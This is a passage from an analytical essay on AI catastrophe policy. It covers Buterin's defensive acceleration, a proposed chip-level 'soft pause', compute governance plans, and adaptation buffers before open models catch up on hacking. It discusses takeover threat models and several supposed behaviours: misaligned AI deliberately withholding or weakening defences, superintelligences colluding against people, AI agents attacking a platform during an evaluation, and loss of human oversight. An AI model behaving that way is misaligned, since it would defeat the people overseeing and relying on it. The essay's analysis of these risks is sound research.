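In *d/acc*, Buterin says that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that the world could build all these defences if it had half a century before strong AI, but that it may have only three years until AI matches people and another three until superintelligence. He responded by adding liability rules and the soft pause, but he calls these "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He still relies on the defences for lasting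 safety, and he matches each to a way AI might take over: cyber defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it makes a plague, and information defence if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another.

Later statements keep the same emphasis. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reports Buterin's view that humanity is not good enough at aligning global values to ensure that a superintelligence would benefit everyone. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. The term suits the existing d/acc programme but adds no defence against a much stronger AI.

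### An adversary that makes the defences

The critics' main reply is that the defenders may have no AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that in the darker ending of AI 2027, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Building a personal assistant that protects its owner from manipulation requires that knowledge. If academics or small companies worked it out in 2028, the leading AI could already be obstructing them through regulation and distraction.

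In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, noted that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so the defences would have to come from the attacker, which could decline to invent the ones that mattered or supply poor versions. He doubted that more companies would help much, since they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Another participant thought one of them might side with people instead, in return for most of the universe's resources, but people would have no way to enforce such a bargain.

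Tom Davidson defended part of Buterin's case, arguing that an AI that held back useful defences would risk exposing itself. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, the company would have grounds for suspicion and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo answered that people would disagree about what the omission meant. He said that outsiders can name many reforms that would stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, yet its failure to adopt them has not led to general agreement that it is malicious. He accepted that the test might work if the whole company already distrusted its AI, and Davidson acknowledged that companies probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

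Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could safely be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal, and expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks six months matters little if the physical infrastructure for defence or takeover takes years to build. On that view, even one company aligning its AI would help a great deal, and governments should avoid merging all development into a single project.

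Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin more than their exchange might suggest. He too worries about treating a single dominant AI as the only way forward. *AI 2027* describes a quick killing, kept simple partly for length, and he suspects that a real conflict would be messier. But the critics are right that Buterin's reply needs at least one capable AI that people can trust, so d/acc cannot replace alignment, and Buterin doesn't claim that it can. This condition is much easier to meet against human attackers, because a terrorist with a good model does not control every other good model, and hospitals and vaccine makers can use their own.

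### Defences that attackers can use

A device that can make and inject a remedy for any poison could also inject a poison. If millions of people wore one, a single flaw in its software would give a hostile AI a simpler weapon than the plague in *AI 2027*. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over centralized, top-down defences and use them to attack, which is one reason he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Filters and masks are good armour because they are hard to use as weapons, but his more futuristic proposals carry more of the danger he warns about.

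Kokotajlo replies that armour is often impractical. People do not wear body armour to the shops, and they rely on the police to catch murderers. He would decide case by case whether to rely on armour, and he thinks superintelligence is a case where safety depends on the character of the most powerful AIs. Buterin made much the same point about body armour in 2023, so they differ mainly about which kind of case AI is.

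Defensive technologies can also be hard to identify. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Defining defence by its effects doesn't help much either, because a country that withholds a vaccine can cause deaths abroad, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen thinks most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses. Buterin accepts that there are borderline cases and compares "defensive" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about its limits. Leaving those cases unsettled is reasonable for a philosophy but less so for a fund that has to choose projects. Gitcoin, a crypto funding platform whose grant rounds Buterin has advised, supports d/acc but complains that nobody has checked which projects really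 defend people and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask".

### Paying for defences everywhere

Having a defence somewhere is not enough, as the fall from 18 to 2.9 showed. A filter protects the people in one room. The building's owner pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to strangers who never catch the disease. Nielsen calls safety a public good that markets tend to undersupply, and asks how Buterin would change the market to make safety profitable. He says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

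Buterin has since put considerable effort into the question of funding. In *d/acc* he describes "deep funding", a way of dividing money among projects that benefit everyone. Jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgments to the comparisons they had no time for. This spares jurors from judging what a project is worth to humanity, a kind of question people answer badly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding may well improve how donors spend their money, but it does not raise the sums needed to refit the world's schools and offices. Liability rules could do more there. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

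In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Yudkowsky asked where to find an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments did not stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. These examples count against assuming that defences will arrive on time just because the technology exists, though they do not prove that defence always comes late.

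Nielsen is also sceptical about the politics of d/acc. He thinks Buterin's polls on delay and monopoly reflect the views of Buterin's followers, many of whom like cryptocurrency because no state runs it. He doubts that many AIs will stay evenly matched, because information industries often end up with one or two winners. He also notes that open-source software leaves most people dependent on the few who can modify it, which matters for a programme that promises to spread power as well as safety.

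In an update the next day, Nielsen described d/acc as an attempt to strengthen what he calls governance feedback loops, in which a worse threat provokes a stronger response, as happened with acid rain and the ozone hole. His greatest concern is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies like the easily made atomic bomb in Bostrom's alternative history. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the central long-run problem of how to avoid discovering them. Hardening could stop some technologies from being recipes for ruin, as clean air might do for certain airborne diseases. For a recipe with no defence, Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy is probably to remain ignorant of it, and that is hard to combine with a programme for accelerating science.

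## Buterin's emergency brake on computing power

Buterin answered critics who thought his defences would come too late by proposing restrictions as well. In *d/acc*, he asks which regulations he would support in the "least convenient world", where AI is very dangerous and superintelligence may be only five years away. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. He would go further only if he were convinced that liability was too weak, and would then support the soft pause, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

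### Liability first

Buterin would start by making the people and businesses that use AI liable for its mistakes, because they decide what a system does, which its developer often cannot foresee. A business that has to pay for its AI's mistakes will prefer the closely steered tools that Buterin favours to an agent that acts on its own. He also thinks that rules aimed at users give companies less reason to keep models secret or to spy on their customers.

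The usual objection to holding users liable is that many are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is large enough to sue. But he accepts part of the objection, and would extend liability to AI developers and to deployers, who offer AI as a service.

Courts can apply liability to harms that no legislator predicted, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But liability is weak against irrecoverable failures, since a lawsuit needs a surviving plaintiff and a working court. Even when a catastrophe is survivable, a company that would go bankrupt paying $10 billion in damages has no more to lose if the damages are $10 trillion. Liability can prevent the worst failures only indirectly, by making companies fix faults that also cause smaller harms. It also doesn't reach armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source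 of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

### The weekly signature

For the soft pause, manufacturers would add a security chip to industrial-scale AI hardware. The chip would let the machine keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check.

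Every machine with the chip, anywhere in the world, would accept the same three signatures, so the bodies could not keep one company's or army's machines running without keeping all the others running. Laptops and phones would not have the chip. Buterin accepts that some computing power would escape the cut, because he does not want kill switches in consumer devices or draconian pressure on small countries.

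Most designs for locking chips would license each chip separately, whereas Buterin's would use one signature for the whole world. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes licences that each name one chip and allow it a set number of clock cycles, so that a regulator can supply approved owners and refuse the rest. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would put thousands of small security blocks in every chip, so that an attacker could not unlock it by tampering with one spot. His blocks use new random numbers to stop owners from reusing old licences. A worldwide signature cannot contain a different random number for each chip, so Buterin's chips would need some other way to recognize an old signature, such as a clock that the owner cannot turn back. He sketches the scheme in a few lines and leaves such problems to engineers.

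### Why he would regulate hardware

Buterin prefers this to rules about particular models because such rules quickly go out of date. His example is SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He defended it against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but later decided that it was too specific to the AI of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had, by his account, trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers were starting to use more of their computing power to run models than to train them. A cut in computing power would affect a dangerous model regardless of what it cost to train.

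Governments also tend to exempt their own armies from safety rules. A lock that opens for everyone or for no one makes such exemptions technically difficult. Buterin similarly objects to export controls because they rely on trusting one side, and he would rather limit everyone equally. He adds that the soft pause would do developers little harm until someone used it.

That last point was his reply to Senator Bernie Sanders, who called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025), Buterin wanted governments to prepare a pause button instead of slowing AI at once. He has since moved closer to Sanders. In a post of November 8, 2026, quoted in Frances's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026), Buterin wrote that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good" because the world needs time to strengthen its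 defences against cyberattacks and biological risks. He argued that little would be lost by the delay, since better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two. But better algorithms would also gradually weaken a soft pause.

### How much time a cut would buy

Suppose that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, and that governments cut the available computing power by a factor of *k*. The remaining machines can do what all the machines could do at the start once *r* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *k*:

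t = log k / log r

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 90 percent cut offset after | 99 percent cut offset after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times less computing power | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times less computing power | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Both rates come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 (roughly three) a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 4.5 months means falling by a factor of slightly more than six a year. If halving took 14.3 months, algorithmic progress would offset a 90 percent cut in computing power in about four years and a 99 percent cut in almost eight.

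Buterin gives a range of 90 to 99 percent for the cut, but the two ends would have very different effects. Two years into a 90 percent cut, the remaining machines would be nine tenths as capable as the full stock was at the start at the threefold rate, and 3.6 times as capable at the sixfold rate. At the sixfold rate, they would have passed the original stock's capability long before the pause ended. With a 99 percent cut, they would remain less capable than the original stock for the full two years at either rate.

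These figures probably understate the delay, because researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs it could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. However, those small runs used about a millionth of the computing power of a large run in 2023, while a 99 percent cut would leave a hundredth. Research could slow much more if AI systems were doing most of it, because the cut would also shut down most of those systems.

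The same paper describes progress as uneven, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. The effect of a pause might therefore last longer than the table suggests, or one discovery might end it early. Algorithms found during the pause would still be usable afterwards, so if the threefold yearly rate continued through a two-year pause, the machines would be nine times as capable when they restarted as when they stopped.

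Buterin expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, which may understate how long hardware controls would last. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and hardware improves at the rate just given, the combined gain over five years is about 44,000-fold. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each much faster than a laptop, would still be well ahead of a laptop improved by that much.

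### Building it before the emergency

No one has built the brake yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those most useful for enforcing a treaty, including locks built into chips, were the least mature. He estimates that the locks would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If chip companies started in January 2027, the brake would be ready between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Buterin was writing in January 2025 about a superintelligence that might arrive in five years, so his signed chips would probably come too late for the emergency he had in mind. They could be ready in time if AI develops as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

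The second delay arises because existing machines have no such lock. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar "pause button", expects it to require new generations of hardware and probably a legal mandate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new chip has the lock. After two years the old chips would still supply a ninth of the total, so the largest possible cut would be 89 percent. A 99 percent cut would be possible only after more than four years.

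Governments could use cruder methods sooner, without waiting for new hardware. They can cut the electricity to any large data centre they know about. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between racks of chips, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections about 4,000 times slower. Training a large model across many racks requires constant communication between them, but answering users' questions requires much less, so existing services could largely continue. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how rival countries could check what each other's machines were doing by recording evidence of each computation and repeating it on independent hardware. A related essay argues that *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. With any of these methods, however, a government could exempt its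 army's data centres, and the feature Buterin values most is that a brake would allow no such exemption.

Hidden machines are a problem for every version of the brake. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding them will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous capabilities come to need fewer chips. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If a million chips, about 5 percent of the total, stayed hidden, a brake could still stop 90 percent of computing power but not 99 percent.

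### Who would stop the machines

Buterin would use the soft pause when nearly superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophe. He has also proposed agreeing on the conditions beforehand. The Israeli news site Srugim, in *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, lists his possible triggers as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, and signs that people are losing control of the technology. The third trigger matters most for an AI takeover, but it is harder to judge because officials can count infections and lost jobs but would have to interpret signs of lost control. Those signs may also appear too late.

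The machines stop unless all three bodies sign, so one worried body could stop them without persuading the others, but one body could also stop them out of spite or under threat. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, the chance of at least one needless worldwide shutdown over ten years would be about 45 percent. Requiring only two signatures would make such shutdowns much rarer, but a body that correctly saw a danger would then have to convince another to withhold its signature too.

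The brake requires a good deal of central power, which advocates of defensive acceleration distrust. The common signature limits abuse, because a signatory could not reward its friends or learn what anyone was computing. But a shutdown would hurt some countries more than others. A country with few AI data centres could threaten one at little risk to itself, and a country that had secretly made unlocked chips might welcome one. The keys would also be an obvious target for a hostile AI, so the brake depends on the same cyber defences it is meant to give people time to build.

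Using the brake would become more disruptive as more of the economy came to depend on AI, because hospitals and banks would lose their AI services along with the laboratories. OpenAI's existing products kept running when it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, a decision that 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* calls expensive.

### A slowdown planned in advance

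The AI Futures Project would slow AI development before an emergency. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In a podcast interview, Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

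The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the governments would find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. The estimate for finding chips is more confident than Epoch AI's tracing supports, although governments could demand customer records that Epoch AI never saw. In the mid-2030s, AI development would stop at about the level of the best human experts, and people would use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

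The plan also has a brake. Kokotajlo wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal collapses, because after a few years the world would have far more chips and a new race would run faster than the one the deal had stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that American data centres would stand in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would stand in Canada on the same terms. This resembles Buterin's weekly signature, except that a rival controls the approval. A rival has a strong motive to watch for cheating, but it can also use that control as leverage in other disputes.

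Forethought doubts that the arrangement would hold. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of recursive self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that caught its rival cheating would have to act within that time, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. Switching chips off for a year, as in the soft pause, is much easier to justify than bombing them. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, which is close to Buterin's position of November 2026.

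Another proposal would build the delay into the chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a working paper of October 2026 in which more than two dozen researchers suggest that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The article adds that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

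### What the brake concedes

Proposing a soft pause means accepting the irrecoverability objection, since the pause is useful only if someone applies it before the failure. "Reversible" has a similarly limited meaning in Plan A, where countries can undo the growth in computing power if their agreement fails but cannot undo a takeover. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the soft pause would also be an extraordinary intervention, because it responds to a harm that nobody has yet suffered and stops the machines of people who have done nothing wrong.

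D/acc remains coherent if its advocates accept the objection, because people can build defences in the time a pause would give them. Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a century of complacency. That may be true of writing secure software or making vaccines, but it would be hard to fit the world's buildings with air filters in two years. Kokotajlo is not sure that even a decade would be enough for alignment.

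The brake would help most against a takeover by a system that needs large data centres. It would do little against an engineered plague if the attackers already had a capable enough model on their own computers. It would help against a permanent seizure of power only if the would-be rulers depended on locked chips and did not control the bodies whose signatures those chips need to run.

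## Using the time before capabilities spread

Researchers who study diffusion would use the time between when one developer builds a dangerous capability and when anyone can download it. That interval already exists, whereas Buterin's brake would create time by stopping machines. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, these researchers doubt that governments can keep a capability scarce permanently, but they think a temporary lead can give enough time to prepare.

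### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the interval to the falling cost of training. A model that labelled images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power, *f_h* converts money into computation, and *f_a* converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders pull ahead again while others reach the level they have left.

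The developers that spend the most will therefore probably reach most of the dangerous capabilities first, and will probably still have better models when those capabilities spread to everyone else. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a "critical period". They want governments to make leading developers test for dangers and share what they find, and to get defenders access to those developers' better models. A security company could then use these models to find holes in software before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

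They also describe cases in which this approach would fail. Leaders lose their advantage once extra performance stops being useful. Some capabilities may favour attackers so heavily that a better model doesn't help, as when a very capable protein model cannot find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. And some dangerous models could need little computing power from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A dangerous biological model that needed as little as AlphaFold might have almost no critical period.

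If capabilities spread only through falling training costs, defenders would usually have years to prepare. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a group with $1 million could match a $100 million model after about four years. The actual wait is much shorter because some companies with large budgets publish their models' weights, so others don't have to train their own. The time defenders have now depends mostly on how quickly a handful of companies can match the leaders and whether they publish the weights.

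### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for deciding how to use this time. It divides the path from AI to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Restrictions act on development and diffusion, and adaptation acts on the later stages. Adaptation includes avoidance, which makes harmful use rarer; defence, which makes it less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage when it does.

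One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Avoidance includes international agreements that help police trace and prosecute the group, and monitoring that catches intruders before they act. For defence, a utility can use AI to find and patch its own vulnerabilities, and share warnings so that the same attack doesn't work on neighbouring utilities. If the power fails anyway, the remedies are that hospitals switch to backup generators, crews restart the grid as they have practised, and compensation spreads the cost.

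Remedy in this sense is mainly containment and recovery, though it requires some preparation, such as buying the generators. It looks much weaker in another example from Bernardi and colleagues, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that seem efficient, until people can no longer oversee them. The proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. An agency could do this to an AI system that ran one corporation, but nobody would have the authority to do it if AI systems also ran the agencies. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as aids to brainstorming and don't vouch for any particular measure. They accept that losing control to misaligned AI could be an existential catastrophe.

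They also warn that some risks could cause "permanent and irreversible damage" if nobody intervenes early. Their example is labour market disruption that leads to mass discontent and instability. That would be harder to repair than the first job losses, but a society could still recover from it. If a failure allows no recovery, only the earlier parts of their framework can help: avoidance, defence and the restrictions that come before both.

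### Delay as a partner of adaptation

None of these researchers wants adaptation to replace restriction. Bernardi and colleagues write that their main worry is being misread as proposing this, and they recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a new model. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to stop the spread of a capability that strongly favours attackers, or of a model that nobody can control, and should prepare the means in advance, including moratoria on particular areas of research. But they doubt that a pause could last without strict global oversight of computing power, because as costs fell, more developers would be able to break it.

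The term "adaptation buffer" comes from Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes rules for the most advanced models, which need to cover only a few enormous computing clusters, from rules against a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The second kind has to cover more machines every year, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

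Toner therefore opposes permanent nonproliferation as a defence against terrorists but supports delay. Developers can extend the buffer by keeping weights private for longer, and testers can start it earlier by recognizing a capability before it fully arrives. She argues that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

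### How long the buffer lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that exercise than a second-tier closed model released seven months before it, so its lag there was longer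 than AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for hacking, which puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months behind.

| Measurement | Capability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
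| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two organizations use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the lag in hacking is still shrinking. Half a year is a reasonable planning figure for hacking, though a cautious defender would assume less. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they are probably slightly stronger than its results suggest. Attackers could also avoid waiting for an open model by stealing a closed model's weights or tricking it into helping them. However, these figures measure the time between public releases, so defenders would have more time if a developer warned them as soon as its own tests revealed a capability.

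This report has no comparable figure for biology, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities. The general lag of about four months is only a rough guide to when an open model might give expert help with a pathogen.

Capabilities also become cheaper as they spread. One full attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was also the weakest, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's. Defenders may therefore face many more attacks, as well as better ones, once the buffer ends.

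### Patches, DNA orders and vaccines

Four to seven months is plenty of time to write most software patches, but getting everyone to install them is harder. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals whose computers still lacked the patch.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, and its developers may publish a repair before the update reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. So defenders have months to look for a flaw, but once they publish the repair they may have only days to deliver it. That is enough time for a browser that updates itself, but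 probably not for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer must approve every change.

Screening DNA orders takes little new technology. Some suppliers have checked orders against lists of dangerous sequences since 2009. The delay is mostly legal and political. President Biden called for screening standards in October 2023, and his administration published them in April 2024. They were due to bind federally funded buyers, but not private ones, a year later. That was about 18 months after Biden's call, or around three times as long as hacking capabilities currently take to spread. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the standards. A government that already had a law could extend screening before capabilities spread, but one that started from nothing would probably be too late.

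Vaccines take even longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorized the first vaccine to complete a large trial. Half the world's people had received a first dose by about November 2021, roughly 22 months after the sequence came out, which is much longer than the buffer of perhaps four months.

Nobody can begin developing a vaccine for a specific new pathogen until that pathogen exists, so governments can use the buffer only to prepare. Toner suggests research on vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can expand quickly, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Of these, stockpiling is the most realistic within six months. Smallpox is an easier case because a vaccine already exists, and governments could use the time to make and distribute more of it.

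The most important defences against an irrecoverable plague therefore won't be ready before the capability spreads unless governments start on them before a model shows it. Bernardi and colleagues include acting on forecasts in their version of adaptation. They cite two American research agencies that funded work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. But acting on forecasts gives up part of the appeal of waiting until a capability has appeared.

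Buffers can also overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new dangerous capability appears every six months, and that each gives defenders a six-month buffer but takes 18 months to prepare for. Defenders would always be working on three at once, and every defence would arrive a year late. Toner concedes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she would not like humanity's chances. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task AI can complete, measured in human working time, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open models are about 5.7 months behind, so by the time they match a given closed model, the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long.

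### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately created a buffer by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to the model so that they could repair their products first. Test results supported this caution. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building attacks, and AISI counted it among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

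Project Glasswing is an example of the staged release that Bernardi and colleagues recommend, and it uses the leaders' advantage that Pilz and colleagues describe. Its best feature is that one repair to an operating system or a browser can protect millions of people outside the programme. Defenders seem to have used the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos, along with signs that AI was finding them in large numbers. But disclosures only measure how many flaws people have found, and each one adds work for hospitals and utilities that were already slow to install updates.

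If the lag of 4 to 7 months had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict when open models would repeat that jump. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that GLM-5.3, announced in August, had not matched Mythos Preview. Counting back 6 to 7 months from August puts GLM-5.3 at a level that closed models had reached by January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

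The Chinese company Z.ai said its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This buffer shows that developers of open models can stage their releases too, but two weeks is much less time than British hospitals had before WannaCry. Controls inside the model can't make up for the missing time, because people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

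In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. A company can create some time by itself before capabilities spread, but other people control most of the defences that need to be prepared.

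### Failures at the first developer

An adaptation buffer protects against misuse by people who obtain a capability late. It does not protect against the first developer losing control of its own system, because that harm starts before the capability spreads. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so a longer wait for open models would have made no difference. Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of bad actors with better tools but none of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

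A model that nobody can control also removes the main advantage of the critical period because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, defenders could hardly rely on such a model to protect them. The period still has some value if the first developer recognizes the danger and doesn't deploy the model. Others can then work on alignment research or rules until a less careful developer is able to build the same thing. But the number of developers able to build it would keep growing, and only one of them would have to deploy it for the first developer's restraint to fail.

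A longer buffer could increase the risk of a permanent seizure of power, because opponents would go without comparable tools for longer. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition even a small lead can bring outsized rewards. Project Glasswing spread the advantage a little by admitting other organizations, though Anthropic chose them. Slow defences against a plague worsen the conflict between preparing for one risk and limiting the other, because a delay long enough to build vaccine factories would also give the first developer years to use its advantage.

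## The reply that smaller failures will give warning

Defenders can prepare during an adaptation buffer only if they know what to prepare for. Advocates of adaptation expect people to learn this from smaller, survivable failures. If such failures reliably come before a catastrophe, a society that fixes the problems they reveal may never need to predict the catastrophe itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the paperclip-fetching robot illustrated that an unreliable system should fail in a minor role and so never be given a more important one. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also mention faults that developers missed and the public found. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected anyone to have. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical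 figures. Both failures were embarrassing, but neither product made important decisions.

The Flash Crash is their example of a failure that led to new rules. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and about five weeks later regulators approved circuit breakers that would pause trading in a single company's shares if the price moved too fast. The episode is only partly reassuring, because the rules adopted after the crash of 1987 did not prevent this one. Those rules had already given the market circuit breakers, but they were not triggered in 2010 because they applied only to larger falls in the whole market.

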